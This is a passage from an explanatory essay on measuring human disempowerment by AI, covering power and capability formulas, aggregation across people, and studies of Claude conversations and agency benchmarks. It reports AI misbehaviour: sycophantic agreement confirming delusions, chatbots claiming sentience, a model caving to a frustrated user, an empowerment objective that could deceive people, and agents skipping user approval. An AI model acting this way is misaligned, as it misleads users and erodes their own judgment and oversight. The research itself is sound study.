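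The usual reply, which also applied to the government payment, is that benefits can be withdrawn when the people receiving them have no control. The board may respond to what residents want, but residents have no way of making it respond. The aristocrats are a poor comparison because they kept the vote and the protection of the courts along with everyone else. The figure of 1 in 1,250 also doesn't capture what people would lose. One voter who gives up the vote loses very little, but any 500,001 of those voters could have removed the government, and once everyone has given up the vote, no number of them can. Asking people one by one how much influence they have would miss almost all of this loss, which is a good reason to measure what coalitions can do instead.

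This reply seems right, but it gives people a reason to keep the power to take decisions back, not to control every decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the same distinction, and does not treat AI taking over a task as a grave concern in itself. A town could give all five board seats to AI and remain in control if its council can dismiss the board at any meeting and its engineers could run the pumps the next morning. Another town might keep three people on the board and have nobody left who understands the pumps. The second town would score better on a measure of who sits on the board, though it is probably in more danger.

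Moon and Boudreaux suggest two measures relevant to both towns. The first is to set minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas such as elections, the military and critical infrastructure. The second is for organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require them to keep the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. The test seems more worthwhile, since an organisation can meet a participation minimum by hiring people to rubber-stamp AI decisions.

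Even if researchers know that people can take decisions back, they don't know what people can do with that power. The residents of a poor town might hold every seat, catch every planted error and be free to dismiss anyone, and still have no running water because there is no money for pipes. People can also gain abilities without any coalition gaining or losing a member. Boudreaux says in the RAND interview that AI has in many ways increased his agency, because he can now build apps and simulations that he never thought he could.

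## The case for measuring what people are able to achieve

The residents who hold every seat on their water board but have no running water differ from Boudreaux, with his new apps, in what they are able to achieve. A third view of disempowerment is that we should measure this ability. On this view, people lose power when the set of goals they could attain if they tried gets smaller, regardless of who sits on the board or how much they earn.

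One attraction of this view is that a person's chance of attaining a goal already reflects her resources and conversion factors, and also her political influence if the goal is to get a law changed. But to track a loss over time, researchers need to reduce a set of goals to a number.

### Counting options

*On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) proposes three axioms for ranking sets of options by the freedom they give. All sets with a single option give the same freedom, because none of them leaves any choice. Two options give more freedom than either one alone. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them gives more freedom. Each axiom seems hard to deny, but together they allow only one ranking, by the number of options in each set.

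A small example shows why. Suppose people in one town can get to work by bus or bicycle, and people in another by train or on foot. The bus alone gives as much freedom as the train alone, so adding the bicycle to both makes bus-or-bicycle equal to train-or-bicycle. Likewise, the bicycle alone gives as much freedom as walking alone, so adding the train to both makes train-or-bicycle equal to train-or-walking. The two towns therefore offer equal freedom, and the same steps work for larger sets of options.

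Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this principle naive, and their result is perhaps most useful as a warning about the axioms. Suppose one job seeker can apply through ten apps that all run the same screening model, and another can write to two employers who read applications themselves. Counting gives the first person five times as many options. The problem is the third axiom, because another app adds almost nothing for someone who already has one, but may add a lot for someone who has none. Counting also leaves out how likely each option is to work out and whether anyone would want it.

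### Channel capacity and POWER

In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure that doesn't count duplicates. They called it empowerment and defined it as the capacity of the channel between a person's actions and the later state of the world. The idea comes from telecommunications. Imagine that someone can send messages only through what she does, to a friend who sees only what happens as a result. Her empowerment is the most information she could get across, in bits:

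empowerment = max [*H*(outcome) − *H*(outcome | action)]

*H* is uncertainty. The bracket is the friend's uncertainty about the outcome minus the uncertainty that remains once he knows her action, and the maximum is over all the probabilities she could assign to her actions. If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes she can bring about. Eight buttons with eight different results give 3 bits. Ten apps that always return the same verdict give 0 bits, and so does a lift that goes to a random floor whichever button she presses.

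The objection about the remote control for the universe applies here. Eight buttons with different effects give 3 bits whether or not they are labelled, because the formula doesn't include what the person wants or knows.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove that this worry is justified in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. In one of their examples, a person has four possible goals and three moves, and an AI decides which of two control panels will work. The first panel has seven switches that have nothing to do with her goals. At each move she can flip one switch or none, which makes 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The second panel lets her attain any one of the goals for certain, at any of the three moves, or do nothing, which makes only 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. An AI that maximised her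 empowerment would therefore choose the first panel, even though it doesn't help her attain any of her goals.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, bring goals into the definition. They were studying whether AI systems with many different goals would tend to seek power, and needed to define it. Their measure, which they write as POWER, is the average over possible goals of how well an agent could do from its current state *s* if it acted perfectly:

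POWER = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

A goal here is a rule *R* that gives every state of the world a reward. *V*\* is the highest total reward the agent could collect, with later rewards discounted by γ, a number between 0 and 1. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't control, and the fraction keeps the result on the scale of a single reward. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. With eight states, it has 8/9, so each extra option adds less than the one before.

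POWER depends on which goals are included in the average. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal were to be in the shut-down state, that state would have the most POWER. POWER also assumes perfect action, which can overstate what a person is able to achieve. One of the possible choices of lottery ticket is the winner, so anyone who can buy a ticket would have the power to win. An unlabelled remote control would likewise give full POWER, because there is a right button for every goal.

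They therefore offer a second version, which replaces perfect action with the best plan the agent knows. Their example has five final states, and only the agent's knowledge changes. With random rewards as before, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random scores 1/2. It scores 3/4 once it has learned to reach three of the states, and 5/6 once it has learned to reach all five.

### From chances to bits

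*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) uses a measure that accounts for people's imperfect knowledge and choices, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* derives a revised version from axioms. Both papers propose an objective for AI systems meant to keep people powerful, but the measure could also describe how people are faring.

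The calculation starts with a single goal, which is any condition that holds in some states of the world and not in others. The person's capability to attain it, *C*, is 1 if the condition already holds and 0 if events have ended without it. Otherwise, *C* is the average of its values in the possible next states, multiplied by a discount γ slightly below 1. Calculated backwards from the end, *C* is the discounted probability that the person attains the goal.

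Suppose a tenant wants her deposit back. A tribunal would take three months, and she would have a 0.8 chance of winning. With a discount factor of 0.95 per month, *C* is 0.95³ × 0.8, or about 0.69. The 0.8 is this tenant's own chance if she pursued the case, allowing for deadlines she might miss and forms she might misread. A lawyer in her place might have a 0.95 chance.

The next step combines the chances for all the possible goals into the person's individual power:

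*I* = log₂(*C*₁^ζ + *C*₂^ζ + … + *C*ₙ^ζ)

The exponent ζ (zeta) has to be greater than 1 so that goals a person can reliably achieve count for more. Heitzig and Potham compare someone who chooses between two certain outcomes with someone who chooses between two coin tosses, and so can get any of four outcomes with probability 1/2. The first person's sum is 2. The second person's is 4 × (1/2)^ζ, which is also 2 if ζ is 1 but less than 2 if ζ is greater than 1.

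Other axioms determine the rest of the formula. Delaying every goal equally should not change which of two situations gives more power, so the formula must raise each chance of achieving a goal to an exponent. It uses a logarithm because power over separate parts of life must add up. Someone who can choose among eight jobs and, independently, four towns has 32 combinations, or 3 + 2 = 5 bits of power.

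The 2026 paper argues from symmetry that ζ should be 2. A person who can bring about any of *k* outcomes with certainty has log₂ *k* bits of power. A person who gets each of the *k* outcomes with probability 1/*k*, whatever she does, has (1 − ζ) log₂ *k* bits. If the first person has all the power and chance has all of it in the second case, the two scores should be equally far from zero on opposite sides, which requires ζ = 2. This is a sensible convention rather than a fact about power, and some of the results below depend on it.

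| How a person attains any of eight goals | Sum of squared chances | Power |
|---|---|---|
| For certain | 8 | 3 bits |
| At even odds | 2 | 1 bit |
| By pressing one of eight unlabelled buttons | 0.125 | −3 bits |

Eight goals at even odds are worth no more than two certain ones, and the same arithmetic would apply to a tool that someone else might take away. The last row answers the objection about the remote control, since labelling the buttons is worth 6 bits. Heitzig and Potham note that an AI with their objective would have a reason to label its buttons properly. (In the 2026 version, the state a person is already in always satisfies at least one possible goal, which keeps power from falling below zero. The examples here leave that goal out.)

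The measure can register that Ines, the translator whose income stayed the same, has lost power. Suppose that over five years her chance of earning a living by translating stayed at 0.9, her chance of setting her own rates fell from 0.8 to 0, her chance of taking August off fell from 0.9 to 0.3, and her chance of translating Danish manuals rose from 0 to 0.9. The sum of the squares of these chances has fallen from 2.26 to 1.71, and her power from 1.18 bits to 0.77, because her gain in Danish doesn't make up for what she lost.

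More options can also reduce power, because people choose imperfectly. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* models a person who faces *k* options, each leading to a different goal, and who picks the one she wants with probability *e*^β/(*e*^β + *k* − 1). A higher β (beta) means she chooses more accurately. With β = 2, ζ = 2 and no discounting, she picks correctly 60% of the time from 6 options and 28% of the time from 20. Six options give her about 1.09 bits of power and 20 give her about 0.65, barely more than the 0.63 from two. The number of options that gives her the most power is roughly (*e*^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), or 6.4 here.

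This fits the common experience of menus that are too long, but it depends on ζ being greater than 1. If ζ were 1, more options would always be better. AI could also raise people's power without adding any options. If good advice raised β from 2 to 4, the same 20 options would give about 3.5 bits.

### Adding up people

Averaging individual scores would let large gains for a few people hide the loss of nearly everything by others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which one person's gains could come with another's losses. A user and a bystander walked to their goals on a small grid, and an assistant was trained to increase the user's empowerment by moving boxes out of the way. Depending on the conditions, the bystander had less empowerment than with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, in between 27% and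 96% of randomly generated layouts, even though nobody had told the assistant to harm anyone. More capable assistants did not always do more damage, and the assistant's objective made a large difference even when the layout stayed the same.

The formula in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* gives most weight to the people with the least power:

*P* = −log₂(2^(−ξ*I*₁) + 2^(−ξ*I*₂) + …)

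Each person adds a term that shrinks as their power grows, so a very powerful person hardly affects the total. The parameter ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula penalizes inequality. With ξ = 1, three people with 2 bits each have an aggregate power of 0.42. If one drops to 0 bits and the other two rise to 5, average power increases from 2 bits to 3.3, but aggregate power falls to −0.09.

The formula also protects a person's last bit of choice, which is the difference between having two guaranteed options and having one. If everyone starts with 1 bit and one person loses hers, no gain to *k* others, however large, can make up for the loss when *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. The paper concedes that this may seem extreme, but defends it by appeal to minimal individual rights.

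This protection may be weaker than it sounds for a whole country, though, because with ξ = 1 it holds against gains to only one other person. Gains of less than two millionths of a bit to each of a million others would be enough to outweigh the loss. To protect one person's last bit against any gains to a million others, ξ would have to be about 20. The country's score would then depend almost entirely on its least powerful residents, and even a small error in measuring their power could outweigh everything else in the score.

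A statistician would also have to correct for population, because every additional person adds a term to the sum. If a country's population doubled and the distribution of individual power stayed the same, its aggregate power would fall by 1 bit even though nobody had lost anything. Dividing the sum by the number of people before taking the logarithm would solve this.

### What a social statistic would need

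Nobody has yet calculated these numbers for a real population. That would require a list of possible goals, a model of how people would behave if they pursued each one, and a way to estimate many people's chances of success. The 2026 paper leaves estimation in large models to later work.

The result depends on how finely the list divides goals. Suppose the list for Ines has separate entries for Norwegian and Swedish manuals, which she can now also take on with a probability of 0.9. Her score five years ago stays at 1.18 bits, because goals she couldn't attain add nothing. Her score today rises from 0.77 to 1.74, so her loss becomes a gain. The paper acknowledges this kind of distortion, which arises when a list divides some goals into many more variations than others. A platform could also create it on purpose by listing its services in enough detail to look empowering.

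One remedy in the paper is to drop the separate list of goals and treat every state in the model of the world as a possible goal. This only shifts the choice of goals to whoever builds the model. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that people care whether a room is clean, not where each dust particle is. If the model recorded every particle, a person who can stir up dust would count as enormously powerful.

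The model of behaviour is also difficult to build because power depends on how people would do at goals they may not have, so records of what they actually did are not enough. The 2026 paper warns that "convenient" but inaccurate models could lead to wishful thinking, especially about human behaviour. For example, a model that assumes people read the terms of service will overestimate their power.

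Researchers could estimate the sum by testing people on a random sample of goals, without having to test every one. They would have to watch each person try each task at least twice, because the measure squares the probability of success, and a single attempt can't distinguish a reliable ability from luck. For example, someone with even odds at each of eight tasks will succeed at about four of them. If researchers record one attempt at each task and square the results, the four successes add up to 4, whereas her squared probabilities add up to 2. She then appears to have 2 bits when she has only 1.

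For AI systems already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a simpler method that needs only two figures from interaction logs: how often users attain the goal they are pursuing, and how many of the listed goals an interaction satisfies on average, intended or not. Suppose there are eight equally likely goals, users attain theirs 80% of the time, and the average interaction satisfies one goal, so a goal picked at random would be met 12.5% of the time. Comparing 80% with 12.5% shows that the outcomes carry at least about 1.7 bits of information, out of a possible 3, about what users wanted.

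That is useful for spotting a decline, but the floor can be above zero even if users never achieve their goals. A scrambled system that always delivered something other than what the user asked for would still reveal a good deal about her wishes. Anyone who used the floor would therefore have to publish the success rate as well. The logs must also record what each user was trying to do, and they omit goals that people have given up pursuing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the floor for monitoring but advise against training AI systems on it, because a system rewarded for the figure would corrupt it.

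### Who chooses the goals

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* counts goals without judging them, aiming to cover any condition a person might want, rather than relying on an official list of important capabilities. Such a list is hard to compile, and an AI would need a deep understanding of meaning to apply it. This approach also avoids imposing a view of what a good life is.

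Martha Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, defend having a list with the example of a hitman. Being able to become one is a capability, but it does nothing for human flourishing and probably works against it. On their reading, people may add to Nussbaum's list, but no society can drop an item from it without violating human dignity.

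Goal-neutral counting has more trouble with harmless goals than with murder. Suppose a person has eight goals she is certain to achieve, including voting and seeing a doctor. She loses those two and gains six new kinds of video entertainment. She now has twelve such goals, so her measured power rises from 3 bits to about 3.6. Few people would agree that she has become more powerful, but the formula treats all these goals alike because one of its axioms requires that labels make no difference.

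London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, show how a list of capabilities could work without adding them up into a total. They start from Sen's set of achievable combinations of functionings, *Q*, and set a minimum level for each fundamental capability, using Nussbaum's ten as their example. A person's real freedom, *Q*\*, consists of the combinations in *Q* that meet every minimum. An interaction with an AI system is morally permissible only if it leaves at least one combination in *Q*\*. More entertainment can't compensate for losing a doctor if the person can no longer reach the minimum for health.

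This condition intentionally sets no requirement for the size of *Q*\*. London and Heidari regard it as a social minimum, and think people may reasonably give up some options in return for a benefit. A second condition protects a person's considered life plans. If Ines can still live decently, her loss of independence satisfies the first condition. It may violate the second, but only if working for herself was part of the life she had reason to want.

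Relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their influence shrinks, could become severe before anyone fell below a threshold, so the minimum is an incomplete measure of disempowerment. It is also unclear where to set the thresholds, as Ratti and Graves acknowledge for Nussbaum's version. London and Heidari wrote their framework to give ethicists and AI developers a common vocabulary, and they do not intend anyone to automate it.

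One compromise, which the 2026 paper suggests as an extension, would be to weight goals by how likely people are to have them. That would resolve the dust particle cases and most of the hitman cases. But it would bring back the problem of adaptive preferences, because the measured loss would shrink if people stopped wanting a say in politics.

It seems better to list the areas of life that matter and count the attainable goals within each, without letting gains in one area cancel losses in another. This requires an open argument about which areas to list. Goal-neutral counting requires much the same argument, but the people who draw up the goals or build the model have it among themselves, where the public is less likely to notice.

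A person can achieve her goals because she has been deceived. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* warns that an AI pursuing the objective it proposes might give people false beliefs about one another when the truth would make them less successful. For example, two neighbours who would otherwise let each other down might both keep their word if an AI told each of them that the other was reliable. The deception would help both get what they wanted, and so raise their scores.

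## The case for measuring whether people judge and act for themselves

The two neighbours who keep their word because an AI lied to them get what they want, but each is acting on a false belief. A fourth view is that this is disempowerment in itself. On this view, empowerment depends on whether people see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values and act on those values, not on how many goals they could attain.

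*Who's in Charge?* states this view most precisely, under the name "situational disempowerment". Two of its four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper includes data, which the power disparity index and the formulas for human power still lack.

### Beliefs, values and actions

The paper's example is a woman deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An AI might falsely convince her that the site is degraded scrubland, when endangered species live there. Or she might know about the species but, while talking to the AI, start ranking economic needs above the environment without noticing, so that her value judgment isn't her own. Or she might avoid both problems but, because she is short of time, ask the AI to draft a public comment and send one that misstates her position. The same can happen in reverse, for instance if an AI pressures a supporter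 of the development into defending the forest.

In the last case she could have written the comment herself. She has lost no skill, right or option, but she still counts as disempowered because the paper defines disempowerment by outcomes rather than capacities. By the same definition, a person can lose a skill without being disempowered.

The definition also doesn't depend on how good or bad a person's circumstances are. A prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his own values. Similarly, the paper doesn't count someone as disempowered if they value deep friendship and keep investing in people but have no close friends because everyone has moved away. In discussing these cases, it says that what matters is the capacity to sense, evaluate and respond, which is in tension with the emphasis on outcomes. The most charitable reading is that "outcomes" covers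 what a person believes, judges and does, but not what results from them.

The paper defines values as principles that guide a person across many situations, not passing preferences. It can therefore respond to the problem of adaptive preferences by saying that if someone has learned from AI-made culture to want less, that reduced desire isn't authentic and can't set the standard. But it is hard to tell which values are authentic. If the woman changes her mind about the forest after an hour with an AI, she may have given in to pressure or been persuaded by a good argument, and the transcript might look much the same in both cases.

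The paper therefore mostly measures the *potential* for disempowerment. It compares this to a doctor's potential to disempower a patient, which comes from controlling her prescriptions and explaining her illness to her. Whether he does disempower her depends on whether he acts in what she considers her interest.

### What 1.5 million conversations show

The sample consists of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations for them. A small model discarded those that had little to do with the subject, such as coding help, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated these from "none" to "severe" for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments and actions. It also described each one, and the researchers saw only summaries of groups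 of similar descriptions.

For beliefs, failing to correct a wrong statistic is mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot is severe. For value judgments, a user who regularly asks the AI to settle right and wrong counts as moderate, and one who trusts only its ethical guidance counts as severe. The model also rated four "amplifying factors", which don't disempower anyone but may make it more likely: vulnerability, attachment to the AI, reliance on it, and treating it as an authority. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), the company's summary of the paper, gives approximately these rates:

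| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| User vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Distortion of actions is the most common kind at the moderate level but the least common at the severe level. This may be an artefact of the scale, because a severe rating for actions requires the user to hand over many decisions across different areas of life, and few single conversations cover that much.

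About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, as did about 5% of those on health and about 5% of those on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. A company could therefore lower its overall rate by attracting more programmers, without improving how its AI responds to anyone.

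The ratings were validated on only 50 conversations, which one person labelled on all seven scales. Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a model that always answered "mild" would miss by more than one level only on severe cases. Rare categories are a bigger problem. If the model wrongly called one conversation in 2,000 severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the severe cases of belief distortion, and a test on 50 conversations could hardly reveal this. The screening model also threw out about 12% of conversations with a moderate or severe rating, which lowers the measured rates. The paper warns against treating its rates as precise, and the contrast between relationships and software is probably safer to rely on than any single figure.

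In the flagged conversations, Claude more often agreed too readily than invented falsehoods, which it rarely did. For example, it would confirm a user's suspicion that someone was following them, and the user would then build on the confirmation. When the conversation was about what to do, Claude typically wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, which users appeared to send unchanged. Most of these users had asked for a verdict or a script, and few pushed back.

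The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some people came back after sending a message Claude had drafted and wrote that "it wasn't me". The researchers treat these rates as a minimum, because a person who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot. They found no actual cases of distorted value judgment, but people whose values had shifted without their noticing would not report it.

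### A rising rate and satisfied users

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so the paper studied trends in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The cause of the rise is unclear. People brought more high-risk subjects to Claude, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in it, or different users may have started leaving ratings. An improvement in the model could also produce the trend. Suppose that out of 100 rated conversations, 40 are complaints about plain mistakes and 4 are potentially disempowering. If a better model prevents 30 of the complaints, the rate rises from 4 in 100 (4%) to 4 in 70 (5.7%), although nobody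 defers to the AI more than before. The rise coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took several months, so the releases can't fully explain it.

Users gave flagged conversations a thumbs up more often than average for all three kinds of distortion. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having judged or acted against their own values, as expected, since regret is one of those signs. But users who had adopted false beliefs stayed more satisfied than average. A satisfaction survey would therefore miss much of what matters on this view and might count some of it as success.

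Approval also matters because developers use human ratings in training, often through a preference model, which predicts which of several answers people would like best. The researchers tested one on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. When it chose the best of up to 32 answers, the share that were disempowering barely changed. The incentive to produce such answers therefore looks weaker than users' thumbs-up ratings suggest, but the preference model also did little to counteract the behaviour.

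### Evidence from other conversations

The study analyzes each conversation in isolation, mostly measures potential rather than actual harm, and covers only one company's users. Later work fills some of these gaps. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, examined how often people hand subjective personal questions to AI, such as whether to quit a job. They used 68,000 prompts from public datasets and 140,000 that 52 people donated from their own histories. The practice grew between 2023 and 2026 in the public data, and the donated histories showed similar trends. The donated sample is small, but it follows the same people over time, so a change in who uses AI is a less likely explanation for the trend. Participants were often unaware of how often they did this and expressed dissatisfaction when they saw the analysis.

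*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines actual harm in 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 users who reported psychological damage. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and the users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs. The researchers chose these users because they had been harmed, so the logs can't be used to estimate how common such harm is. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested current chatbots on transcripts from 18 such users and found that the chatbots still behave similarly.

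Anthropic has also reported some improvement. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that Claude was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with or praised people too readily, in 9% of conversations where they asked what to do in their own lives. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality, and it was twice as high when people argued with Claude. The company then trained newer models on relationship scenarios, and in a stress test on that subject, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor. However, the transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. The alternative matters because someone who would otherwise have asked a domineering brother may judge more independently with a slightly sycophantic chatbot.

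Delegation alone is a poor sign of disempowerment. Anthropic gave Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab access to aggregate data on about 250,000 conversations with Claude from the spring of 2026. People delegated consequential tasks in over half of them, but they also set the direction in nearly three-quarters, and they usually adapted what Claude produced.

### Testing the assistants

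Researchers can also test whether an assistant's behaviour supports people's agency. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, wrote tests for six such behaviours, with 500 simulated messages for each. A judge model starts from ten points and deducts from there. For example, if a student asks for help solving a statistics problem without being told the answer, an assistant that gives the answer loses seven points.

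| Behaviour | Average score of 25 models |
|---|---|
| Respecting the user's unusual values | 42% |
| Correcting misinformation | 40% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39% |
| Encouraging learning | 34% |
| Keeping social boundaries | 33% |
| Asking clarifying questions | 24% |

Support for agency doesn't seem to be a single trait. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting unusual values. Newer models don't reliably do better either. Versions of Claude 3.5 scored around 90% on social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored 12% to 24%.

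In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models in six-turn conversations. On tests adapted from *HumanAgencyBench*, the models showed the desirable behaviour 73% of the time and avoided the undesirable behaviour 46% of the time. These figures aren't comparable with the older scores, because the tests and the scoring differ. The longer conversations do show how a model responds when a user presses it, which a single message can't. A simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, to help weigh a stable job against an offer in another city. The model began with a balanced framework, but when the user grew frustrated and demanded an answer, it wrote "Turn down this offer." When challenged, it conceded that it had been too certain.

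AI agents' judgments about when to consult the user are a poor guide to what they do. In *DelegationBench* (2026), every model judged that proposed actions needed the user's approval more often than it stopped to ask when doing a task itself.

These benchmarks measure the assistant, so a high score doesn't mean that its users think for themselves. They also build in disputed judgments about agency. *HumanAgencyBench* deducts points when an assistant makes a major decision at the user's request, whereas *Who's in Charge?* does not treat deference as disempowering in itself. Someone who asks an assistant to choose between two jobs after weighing them for months may be acting entirely on her own values. When 468 people rated the assistants' answers as a check, they agreed only weakly with one another. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against using the scores as a ranking or a target, which seems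 right. The scores are more useful for noticing that a particular behaviour has changed, as with Claude's social boundaries.

### Unused abilities and missing options

The capability view and the situational view differ most clearly on two people from the earlier example. Ines is a translator who depends on a single platform, and her colleague has nine loyal clients but signs whatever a chatbot gives him.

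The colleague could catch the errors if he read the drafts, so a measure of what he could achieve with reasonable care would show no problem. Defenders of the capability approach might compare him to Sen's fasting person, who could eat but chooses not to. But a person who fasts knows that she is fasting. The colleague is failing by his own standards without knowing it, because he cares about delivering accurate manuals and believes that he is doing so.

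A capability measure can detect some of this if, like Heitzig and Potham's, it uses his real chance of success given his habits. If he would keep trusting the chatbot even when he wanted an accurate manual, his chance of producing one is low. Such a measure would still miss the deceived neighbours, whose false beliefs make them more successful.

To find out how common the colleague's problem is, researchers would have to separate people who lack an ability from people who have it but don't use it. *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (Constantin, 2026) reports a study in which people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time. That figure doesn't separate the two groups, but testing the same people without AI would. If 70 out of 100 people answered correctly on their own, but only 20 did when an AI suggested a wrong answer, at least 50 had an ability they didn't use.

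Ines is the harder case for the situational view. She still judges every draft for herself, so on this view she has lost nothing. The same would be true of a country of well-informed citizens who wrote honest letters to a government that no longer had any reason to read them.

The measure could even improve as options disappear. Suppose 1,000 people a year choose between job offers, and 100 of them let an AI choose. If hiring falls so that only 200 people still have two offers, and the same share defer to an AI, that number falls to 20. The measure would then show 80% fewer worrying conversations, although people are just as likely to defer. Dividing by the number of decisions removes this false improvement, but the rate stays at 10% and doesn't reflect the 800 people who no longer have a choice to make.

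*Who's in Charge?* acknowledges that gradual disempowerment narrows the range of actions open to people, but leaves measuring this to future work. It also suggests how its own subject might contribute to gradual disempowerment. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the teams' work expresses the AI's values more than their members', important parts of the economy and culture could drift away from human values before AI replaces anyone. This is plausible, but the conversation data don't test it.

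*ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes assessing AI agents on two timescales. The assessor would ask whether the agent supported a decision in each episode without overstepping its authority or hiding uncertainty, and whether the user became more or less able to act independently over a longer period. This would cover the colleague's carelessness and Ines's fading skill. It would miss her clients' refusal to accept files from outside the platform, which doesn't depend on her skill or the assistant's behavior, so a researcher would have to learn about that from the clients.

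## Whether existing development indices and agency surveys would notice

International agencies already publish indices inspired by the capability approach, and several large surveys include questions about how much say people have over their own lives. If AI were eroding people's abilities or influence, some of these data might already show it, though in a rich country most would show little. A few of the survey questions come close to what a researcher would need.

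### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published the Human Development Index (HDI) since 1990, and Sen helped to design it. The index covers health, education and income, and it first puts each indicator on a scale from 0 to 1:

(actual value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set the limits at 20 and 85 years for life expectancy, 0 and 18 for the years of schooling a child can expect, 0 and 15 for the average years of schooling adults have had, and $100 and $75,000 for national income per person. The education index is the average of the two schooling scores. Income enters as a logarithm, because an extra dollar probably expands capabilities less when people are richer. The HDI is the geometric mean of the three results:

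HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

A country's Human Development Index (HDI) can rise while its people lose abilities. Suppose life expectancy is 82, children can expect 16 years of schooling, adults have had 13, and income per person is $50,000. The HDI is then 0.923. Over the next fifteen years, AI improves medicine and makes firms more productive, so life expectancy rises to 84 and income to $75,000. Young people find fewer jobs and stay in education longer, which raises expected schooling to 17 years and the adult average to 13.5. The HDI rises to 0.968. Meanwhile, students have let models write their essays, and half of all adults can no longer follow a contract or check a bill without help. These losses don't lower the HDI because it counts years of schooling and not skill, and the shortage of jobs raises it by keeping young people in education.

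Adding a measure of skill would help, but gains in one dimension can still offset losses in another. If statisticians cut both schooling figures in the first year of the example by 5%, the HDI would fall from 0.923 to 0.907. A rise in income from $50,000 to about $69,000 would cancel the fall.

UNDP also publishes a version that adjusts for inequality. If half of a country's households have $20,000 each and the other half have $180,000, the adjustment cuts the income index by 40% and the whole index by about 16%. This version would therefore register AI profits going to a few owners. But it uses disposable income (after taxes and benefits) or consumption. If the state shared out the profits evenly, the adjustment for income would disappear, even though households would depend on the state's goodwill.

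Another UNDP index, on gender inequality, has a component called empowerment. It consists of women's and men's shares of seats in parliament and the percentage of each who have some secondary education. In UNDP's worked example, women hold 35.3% of the seats in Germany and men hold 64.7%. The two shares add up to 100% no matter how much parliament decides.

The HDI would register absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, because lives would get shorter. Its recent changes are weak evidence about AI, though. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. Outside the pandemic years, this was the slowest progress since the index began. UNDP connects the slowdown to pressure on the natural world and to broken relationships between people. But the HDI averages lifespans,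 schooling and income, so a slowdown could have many causes, and the index doesn't identify them.

### Testing adults' skills

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, measures skill directly in its Survey of Adult Skills. Interviewers visit people aged 16 to 65 and give them tasks in literacy, numeracy and problem solving. In a literacy task, someone might have to find a rule in a notice or compare claims on two web pages. The most recent round, from 2022 and 2023, covered about 160,000 people in 31 countries and economies.

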